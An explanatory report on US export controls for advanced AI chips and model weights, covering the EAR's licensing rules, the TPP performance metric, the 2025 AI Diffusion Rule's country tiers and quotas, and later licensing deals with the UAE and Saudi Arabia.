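# US export rules for AI models and chips: allied states and the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms

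## How US export licensing applies to AI chips and models

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission, called a license, before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian products and "dual-use" products, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Most products never need a license, but since October 2022 BIS has required licenses for the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China, and it has changed the terms every year since.

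BIS (2023) justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that AI models trained and run on data-center chips of this class can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority and exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, so a chip rule can bind companies on the day it is published. After companies complained about the short notice they got in 2022, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

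### What counts as an export

Under the basic definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, any shipment or transmission out of the United States is an export, including a file emailed abroad. An item that passes through one country on its way to another is an export to the final destination, so chips sent to Shenzhen through Singapore are an export to China.

The EAR still apply after an item has left the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a *reexport* as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If a Dutch distributor sells its Nvidia servers to a customer in Turkey, the distributor may need a license from Washington, even though no American takes part in the sale. An *in-country transfer* is a change of user or use within one foreign country, such as when a Malaysian company sells its servers to another company in Malaysia. Each later owner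 of a chip has to ask the same licensing questions as the first exporter.

A *deemed export* is the sharing of controlled technology (in the EAR, roughly, know-how) or source code with a foreign person in the United States. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residency, BIS treats that as an export to China. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, letting the engineer look at the designs is enough, and so is a conversation about them. BIS determines the destination country by the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The deemed export rule does not cover compiled programs or hardware, so the same engineer can run jobs on a controlled chip in California without any deemed export of the chip.

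Much of the trade in AI chips never passes through the United States. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a finished server can go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia. BIS claims authority over that sale through the *foreign direct product rule*, which applies the EAR to foreign-made items if their makers used certain US technology, software or tools. Advanced chipmaking depends on American design software and production machines, so in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip.

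There are several such rules, and BIS aims each one at a particular combination of items, destinations, buyers and uses, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS wrote the first rule for advanced chips in October 2022 to cover those bound for China, and later extended it to the whole world. The worldwide scope was still in force after November 2026, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

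All of this determines only whether BIS has jurisdiction. A sale can fall under the EAR and still need no license. The chip is the first thing to check when deciding whether one is needed.

### How a chip becomes controlled

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of products that may need an export license. Each entry has a five-character code, which BIS explains in its *Definitions of Terms*. The first digit stands for one of ten categories and the letter for one of five groups, so 3A090 falls under electronics (3) and equipment and components (A). Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Some servers fall under other entries, such as those for information security, because they encrypt data. BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to those entries so that a controlled chip stays controlled inside these servers.

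The measure that decides whether a chip belongs in 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

The full entry is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step of the matrix arithmetic in AI. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it prevents a chip from getting a higher score just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

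Take the Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia rates its main version at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits the chip is half as fast but the numbers are twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Where the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. BIS uses the chip's speed on dense data. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high, which the chip reaches only on "sparse" data, where it can skip many of the zeros. Using the advertised speed gives a TPP of nearly 32,000, twice the correct figure.

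The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A chip at or above it falls under paragraph 3A090.a, the stricter of the two paragraphs for processors. Because buyers could get around this threshold by ordering more, smaller chips, a second test uses *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls under 3A090.a if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it falls under 3A090.a. With an area of 500 square millimeters, its density would be 4, and it would fall under the milder paragraph 3A090.b. At 700 square millimeters, it would fall under neither. Chips for other markets, such as gaming, are outside both paragraphs as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

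### The rules of 2022 and 2023, and the country groups

The two list entries date from October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages on October 7, 12 and 21, and dealt with exports to China of chips, the computers built around them, and the machines for making chips. The original criteria for a chip included how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best products with slower connections.

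In October 2023, BIS rewrote entry 3A090, replacing the connection-speed test with thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. It also extended a license requirement that had applied to China and Macau to dozens of other countries, using lists it already kept for other purposes.

| Country group | Why BIS lists a country there | Effect on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
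| D:1 | National security concerns | License required since the October 2023 rule |
| D:4 | Missile technology concerns | License required since the October 2023 rule |
| D:5 | US arms embargo (China, Russia, Iran and others) | License required; BIS normally refuses |
| A:5 and A:6 | Partners with easier access to US goods | Cancels the D:1 or D:4 requirement for a country on both lists |

Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately each time. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

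Borrowing the lists had odd results, because D:4 exists to stop the spread of missiles and a country's place on it has no obvious connection with the risk that AI chips sent there will end up in China. The United Arab Emirates needed chip licenses from 2023 because it was on D:4. When BIS moved the country from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026, the chip requirement would have lapsed, so the agency added a clause to keep it for Emirati buyers it had not approved (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

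BIS also does not always enforce the regulations as written. From January 2025, the EAR required a license to send 3A090.a chips to any country. From May 2025, according to the Federal Register notice, BIS enforced this requirement only for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries without A:5 or A:6 status, and for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. In November 2026, BIS amended the text to restore the three-group requirement and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

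### Exceptions, and how BIS decides

An exporter that needs a license can sometimes use a *license exception* instead, which is a standing permission in the EAR to ship without applying if the exporter meets its conditions. The main one for chips is Notified Advanced Computing, which BIS created in October 2023. Exporters using it must notify BIS of certain sales in advance. It covers data-center chips in the milder 3A090.b band and chips with a TPP above 4,800 that are not meant for data centers, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card (about 5,300). The H100 does not qualify because it is a data-center chip outside the 3A090.b band.

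Everyone else has to apply for a license, and the review policy then matters as much as the requirement, because two countries facing the same requirement can get different results. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS refuses the license unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under *case-by-case review*, it judges each sale with no presumption either way. In October 2023, BIS adopted a *presumption of approval* for most chip sales to D:1 and D:4 countries.

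A change in January 2026 shows how much turns on this. In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency moved some sales to China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips had to have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, a class that includes Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. The license requirement itself stayed. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

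- American customers would not wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments to China and Macau would total no more than half of what US customers had received of the same product;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote use;
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test samples from each shipment before it left.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

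The new policy covered only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in third countries. A Chinese company could thus have an application for H200s in Shanghai considered on its merits but expect a refusal for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur. This difference is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping computing power out of China, and BIS did not explain it in the rule.

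### What triggers a license requirement

Picture a server with eight H100s, and suppose a US company wants to sell it.

The *destination* alone is enough to require a license for a sale to a buyer in China, but not for a sale to a buyer in Japan. If the buyer in Japan is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, however, the sale needs a license because of where its parent is *headquartered*. The headquarters test dates from the October 2023 rule, and BIS (2026) told exporters in guidance of May 31 that it still applied.

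The buyer could instead be a wholly Japanese company that plans to rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese customer. Until November 2026, the chip rules would not have required a license for any part of that plan. Now the *end use* can make a license necessary. End-use rules are older than the AI controls. BIS has long had them for missiles, for example, and they can apply to products that are not on the control list.

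Finally, the government can require a license by naming a specific company or item. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and organizations that need a license for items that others can buy freely. It can also notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular item or transaction. In June 2026 the government in this way singled out two AI models from Anthropic, the US developer of Claude.

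A seller that passes one test must still pass the others. When BIS approved a list of buyers in the United Arab Emirates to receive chips without a license, it said the end-use and end-user rules still applied.

A customer's plans are harder for a seller to find out than a destination, and here the EAR rely on a standard of *knowledge*. The new end-use rule, for instance, applies only if the exporter has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will be used for the forbidden purpose. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" as well as certainty, according to the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. BIS also infers awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them, so a salesperson who suspects that the customer is a front and decides not to ask has knowledge under the EAR.

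To make knowledge harder to deny, BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that a seller has to resolve before shipping. It added five in October 2023 and eight more in December 2024. Liability does not always require knowledge, though. If a company ships a controlled chip straight to China without a license, BIS can impose a civil penalty even if it was an honest mistake. Knowledge alone is not enough for criminal charges, because prosecutors have to show that the violation was willful.

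### Selling, renting, sending weights, answering prompts

Export law developed around the transfer of physical goods, so it applies well to chip sales but poorly to chip rentals. A company in Beijing that rents H100s in a Malaysian data center never possesses the chips. It sends data and instructions over a network and gets results back.

BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power in this way is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed the position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The decision came years before anyone trained a large AI model on rented chips, but it meant that Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad after the chip controls stopped them from buying the chips. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring a license for the chips when the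 exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Sending the weights abroad is an export. In January 2025, BIS created a control list entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models (the E stands for technology). The agency never enforced the rule that contained the entry, and it deleted the entry in November 2026. No entry on the control list now names model weights. Outside the embargoed countries, BIS can now require a license for them only through the end-use rules, the Entity List and letters to individual companies.

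Answering a user's prompts transfers the least, because the weights stay on the developer's computers and the user abroad receives text, code or images. BIS has issued several advisory opinions on a similar case, commercial software that runs on a US server. According to Wiley's summary, there is no export when foreign users work with the software remotely, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, software license key or controlled technology. An ordinary chatbot conversation seems to meet those conditions. An answer that contained controlled technology would not, and its content could itself be an export. However, the opinions concern conventional software, and whether access to an AI model can itself be an export became legally disputed in June 2026, when the government required licenses for the two Anthropic models.

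## The January 2025 rule that sorted countries into three tiers

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued its most ambitious AI rule up to that point, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exemptions for certain countries, companies and small orders. It also added the weights of advanced AI models to the control list.

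The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply. On May 13, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas described below never limited anyone. The quotas still show how much computing power US officials thought it was safe to let each foreign country have.

The earlier chip controls reflected a concern that even a few advanced chips could help a Chinese military laboratory. The new rule targeted large numbers of chips in almost any country, because training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips in one cluster.

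### Which countries were in which tier

The first tier consisted of 18 allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose countries whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security and foreign policy interests.

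A new exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let buyers in these countries get chips without a license if their ultimate parent company had its headquarters in the first tier or the United States. A Brazilian bank's office in Paris, for example, did not qualify. Each buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the first tier, and not to rent those companies computing power for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet published with the rule, described chip sales to the 18 countries as unrestricted, which was nearly accurate.

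The rule changed almost nothing for the third tier, which was Country Group D:5 and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for sales to those places and to companies headquartered there.

Every other country was in the middle tier, including close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). The tier also included India and 19 of NATO's 32 members. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) compared the arrangement to a train on which the first tier travels first class, the middle tier sits in coach and the third has no ticket.

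### The country quota and the exception for small orders

A sale to a middle-tier country needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up a quota of 790 million TPP, which had to last from 2025 through 2027, and after that its policy was to refuse. The H100's unrounded score is 15,832, so the quota in H100s was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

A chip with twice the H100's score would use up the quota twice as fast. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward it, and chips that broke, went missing or left the country stopped counting. Sellers had to attach a purchase order to each application, which made it hard to reserve part of a country's quota without a real customer. Licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

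Every middle-tier country got the same quota, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could import only as many chips as Malta, with about half a million people. This makes some sense if the aim is to prevent any one country from building a cluster large enough to train a leading model, because population doesn't matter for that. But the White House described the quota as a way to share out computing power for hospitals, banks and government offices, and equal quotas are hard to defend for that purpose.

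A government could double its country's quota, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 99,800 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. According to the White House, such an agreement would also align the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. The list BIS created for countries that had given the assurances was empty when the rule came out.

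Small orders did not count against the quota. Under an exception called Low Processing Performance, one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a license. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. A corporate group counted as one buyer, so a company could not increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities and medical institutions, to fall under this limit.

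The exception did not limit the number of buyers in a country. Thirty unrelated companies could together have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's entire three-year quota. BIS would at least have known about the bigger shipments, because exporters had to notify it before shipping 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

### Validated end users

A company that wanted far more chips could apply to become a *validated end user*, which BIS would vet once and then allow to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this program to data centers in October 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule split it into universal and national versions.

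Companies headquartered in the United States or a first-tier country were eligible for universal status, which let them build data centers anywhere outside the third tier with a single authorization. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and first-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

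For an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s, those limits would have been 250,000 chips in the middle tier as a whole and 70,000 in any one middle-tier country. The company could have installed more chips in Poland than all ordinary buyers there could have bought under the country's quota. BIS intended this. Officials wanted American cloud providers to act as gatekeepers to AI in these countries, according to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

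Companies from any country outside the third tier could apply for national status, but they needed a separate authorization for each country where they wanted to build. Each company had its own limit in each country, and its chips did not count against the country's quota. The limit rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need and set the limits about 12 months behind that estimate.

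| Limit in the middle tier | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country quota after a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 (per country) | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 (per country) | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

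In return, both kinds of company had to meet many conditions. They had to be free of ties to the military and intelligence services of countries such as China, and remove any dependence on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment. Twice a year, they had to report to BIS how many controlled chips each facility held. The physical security rules banned windows in the server core and required a response to intrusion alarms within 15 minutes. An applicant for national status also had to list its current and potential customers and explain how it could show its chips were still in the right country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the data center and secure servers nearby.

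The rule was inconsistent about whether national status required an agreement between the United States and the host government. The section on applications provided that the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting the status, but the guidelines at the end of the rule made an agreement a condition of eligibility. If BIS had followed the guidelines, a company in a country without an agreement could not have obtained national status, however good its security was.

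### One order from Poland

Suppose a Polish company had wanted 30,000 H100s for a data center near Warsaw in the summer of 2025, with the rule in force. The order would have come to about 475 million TPP. The exception for small orders would have been little help, since its limit of 1,700 chips a year meant the company would have needed almost 18 years to get them all.

With an ordinary license, the order would have used 60% of Poland's quota through 2027 and left about 19,900 H100s for all other Polish buyers who needed a license. BIS would have presumed approval until the quota ran out. If earlier applicants had already taken 25,000 H100s, the order would have exceeded the quota by 5,100, and the company would have had to shrink it or wait for the Polish government to negotiate a doubling of the quota.

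National validated status would have suited the company better. The limit that summer was about 80,000 H100s, well above the company's order, and the chips would not have counted against Poland's quota. But the company would have needed to meet all the conditions above, and possibly to wait for an agreement between the Polish and US governments. It also could not have trained a model above the rule's threshold at the site without BIS's permission.

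The Polish company's remaining choice was to rent computing power from an American company with universal status. The American company could have built the data center under its own 7% limit and would have owned the chips.

It is less clear how the rule would have treated a German company that built the same data center in Poland without validated status, because two paragraphs of the regulation covered that case. One gave a presumption of approval to companies with headquarters in the first tier, and the next applied the quota to anything going to a middle-tier country. BIS's introduction to the rule favors the presumption of approval.

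### The control on model weights

The chip quotas were meant to limit who could train the most advanced models, and entry 4E091 was meant to limit who could obtain them once trained. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

BIS used training operations as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more computing power are generally more capable, and it said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The notes to the entry explain how to count, using a simple network as the example:

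**training operations = 6 × N × D**

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data, which for a language model are tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to produce an output and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

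Developers often train a model partly on text written by another model. If more than 10% of the training used unpublished data from one such model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. Without these requirements, a company could have done most of the computation in an uncounted model and stayed below the threshold.

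According to Winter-Levy, no existing model met the threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2025. But a middle-tier country could have reached it in about two months by putting its whole quota of 49,900 H100s into one cluster and running them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The quota alone would not have kept such models out of the middle tier. BIS was counting on the leading developers to be using much larger clusters by then.

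Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, citing independent safety research and small companies that build products on them. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody has a motive to steal a model when a better one is free. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models as the best open model improved. The rule did not require that open model to be American, so a release by a Chinese company could have exempted American closed models from the license requirement.

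The license requirement for the weights that remained under control applied worldwide, with a presumption of denial for companies from outside the first tier. BIS said it was this strict because a thief who copies the weights once has the model permanently and can pass it on, and because having the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. Companies from the United States and the first tier could use the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception, and could store weights in the middle tier if the facility met the security standards. An American developer could therefore have run its best model in a data center in India, but BIS would normally have refused to license a copy to an Indian company.

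A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on controlled chips, even if no American had worked on the model. If a French developer had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France, it would have needed a US license to send the weights to a Brazilian customer, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. The customer could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule added no restrictions on that kind of access.

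### BIS's case for the tiers

BIS argued that a worldwide license requirement was needed because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. As long as exports to some countries need no license, a buyer can set up a company in one of them and buy chips without BIS seeing the sale. Requiring a license everywhere would show BIS where the chips were going, and the exceptions would spare low-risk buyers most of the paperwork.

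This explains the worldwide requirement, but BIS drew the line between the first and middle tiers for another reason. It wanted the most advanced training to stay in countries where theft and diversion are least likely. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for this training in the United States and closely allied countries. Other countries would get the same capabilities later, once the government better understood the risks of each generation of models.

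The administration also wanted to stop handling large sales to the Gulf one at a time, as it had since the October 2023 rule. Winter-Levy recounts that the Emirati company G42 got its chips only after months of negotiations in which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. US officials liked the result but could not repeat the process for every country that wanted a large data center. Validated status was meant to get similar concessions through a standard application.

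The rule had supporters in both parties. According to Winter-Levy, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised the approach in the Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term.

### The chip makers' objections

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule. On the day BIS announced it, Nvidia published a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, who called the rule "sweeping overreach" and said BIS had drafted it in secret. Finkle argued that the rule would do nothing for US security because it controlled technology already widely available in gaming computers.

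The point about gaming computers was weak. The worldwide license requirement did cover the strongest gaming cards, but the same rule extended an existing exception to chips not meant for data centers. Sellers could therefore still ship these cards without a license to any country outside the third tier, except to companies headquartered in a third-tier country.

The industry's better argument was about competition. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the rule would hurt American chipmakers by giving up foreign markets. Oracle, which called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea", argued along with Nvidia that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba. This was plausible, since a country that had used up its quota would have had an obvious reason to approach Huawei. Both companies also had a great deal of money at stake,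 and Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States.

Officials had considered this danger at length over the previous year and, Winter-Levy reports, argued that China had no chips to spare. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still stockpiling and smuggling foreign chips for use at home. This argument was good for 2025 but weaker for 2027, the last year of the quotas. Winter-Levy accepted that American leverage might erode as China learned to make advanced chips in volume.

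### The objections of middle-tier states

The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the first tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 that were left out: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal, Luxembourg, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

Goods move between these countries without customs checks, and a company from one can normally do business in all the others. Members of the Parliament objected that the rule divided this single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. The rule's terms support their objection. A German company could buy H100s without a license but would have needed BIS's permission to resell them to a customer in Prague. A Czech company's Munich subsidiary could not have used the first-tier exception, because its parent was outside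 the first tier. A German cloud provider that had bought its chips under that exception could not have rented them to a Lithuanian start-up for training a model above the threshold, even if the chips never left Germany.

Two members of the European Commission responded on the day of the announcement. Their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security, offered it an economic opportunity and posed no risk to it. European researchers worried that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on the EU's supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025).

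Most of these countries would not have come close to their quotas. Winter-Levy expected the rule to matter mainly to the few countries that wanted to build very large data centers and had the means to do so, and 49,900 H100s would have been a large number for a country the size of Slovenia or Malta. Governments that wanted more could negotiate to double their quotas, and their companies could apply for validated status.

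The complaint about unequal treatment still stands, because BIS published its two criteria but did not explain how each country measured up. EU members share one export control regulation, although national authorities issue the licenses, so it is unclear why Spain passed and Portugal failed. There may have been good reasons, such as weaker enforcement or more Chinese investment in some countries. But a government that wanted to move to a better tier could not have learned from the rule what to fix.

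### The decision not to enforce the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Critics had been making similar arguments since January. Kessler said the new administration would share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

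The Biden administration had said much the same about its own aims. The announcement offered no other way to decide which countries and companies to trust with large numbers of chips. BIS promised a replacement rule. In the meantime, it published guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips to train or run Chinese AI models, and on how companies could spot diversion in their supply chains.

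Despite its title, the announcement left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations. Removing it required a further rule, which BIS said it planned to publish. Until then, exporters had to work with a text that BIS had told them it would not enforce, which caused particular confusion over sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

The US rules now treated EU countries equally again, but the United States still wanted to influence where their chips ended up. The South China Morning Post reported that, in a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU said it would buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt US security standards to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

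## Agreements with the Gulf states and other partners after the tiers were dropped

After dropping the three tiers, BIS went back to enforcing the chip rules by country group, so most US allies could buy AI chips without a license. It never created another general system for friendly countries. The Gulf states still needed licenses, and two of them, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, wanted to build some of the largest data centers in the world. The Trump administration negotiated an agreement with each government and licensed individual companies.

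The Biden administration had also licensed Gulf projects one at a time, but they were much smaller than the deals of 2025. In 2024 it approved a sale of Nvidia chips, including a sizable order of H100s, to G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, according to Semafor. GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE* reports that the administration also let Microsoft send chips to a UAE facility on condition that Chinese officials and people under US sanctions could not use it.

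### The announcements of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 and its US partners would build data centers there with 5 gigawatts of power, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The National (2025) reported an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The UAE's quota under the Diffusion Rule, issued that January, would have been about 49,900 of the older H100s over three years.

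The two governments announced the campus together with a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the framework included joint commitments to protect the technology, and the campus was to meet "robust US security standards". The White House said the UAE would also build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the Emirati data centers (Sun, 2025).

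According to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*, neither the White House nor the State Department specified which chips the campus would get, but the two governments promised to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* puts the partnership's limit at 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year.

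Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain announced large deals with US chipmakers in the same month, but the US and Saudi governments did not sign an AI partnership until November.

### The licenses of November 2025

G42 and Humain got their licenses six months later. On November 19, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that each company could buy up to 35,000, which the statement's wording had left unclear.

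Nvidia rates the processor in the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 60,000. For each company, the license then comes to:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

G42's license alone therefore covered about 2.7 times the quota the UAE would have had through 2027. The figure could be twice as high, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module containing two of these processors, and Commerce did not specify which it meant.

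American companies also needed licenses for their own data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had received licenses in September for computing power equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not list. Commerce said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may not have been settled when it announced the approvals. But Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote that the company had received "full export control approvals", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. The Export Control Reform Act makes license files confidential by default, so outsiders cannot check what each company promised or whether G42 and Humain got the same terms.

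### How G42 monitors its chips

G42 has been more open about its security measures than Commerce has about the license conditions. In February 2026, G42 announced a system for controlling how customers use the US chips in its data centers. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) described the system as an answer to US fears that China could get American technology through the Gulf. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that month that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" for American policymakers.

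According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system cryptographically tracks every job on a cluster, down to the individual token, and continuously checks that users are authorized. US partners can see the results in real time. G42 was still piloting the system in the second half of 2026.

A system like this should catch an unauthorized user who gets into the cluster. It is less clear how it would catch an authorized Emirati company secretly running jobs for a Chinese one, because the records would show an approved customer doing ordinary work. Investigators would still have to find out who owned the customer and who received the results. Helberg also called the framework voluntary. Unless BIS has also made it a license condition, G42 could presumably weaken it without violating the EAR.

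### The UAE's new status in July 2026

When BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 in July 2026, alongside India, South Korea and many European countries, it exempted only certain buyers from the chip license requirement, according to the Federal Register:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027;
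- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautioned that some UAE companies might benefit less than headlines suggested. An Emirati bank or university that wants its own H100s still needs a license.

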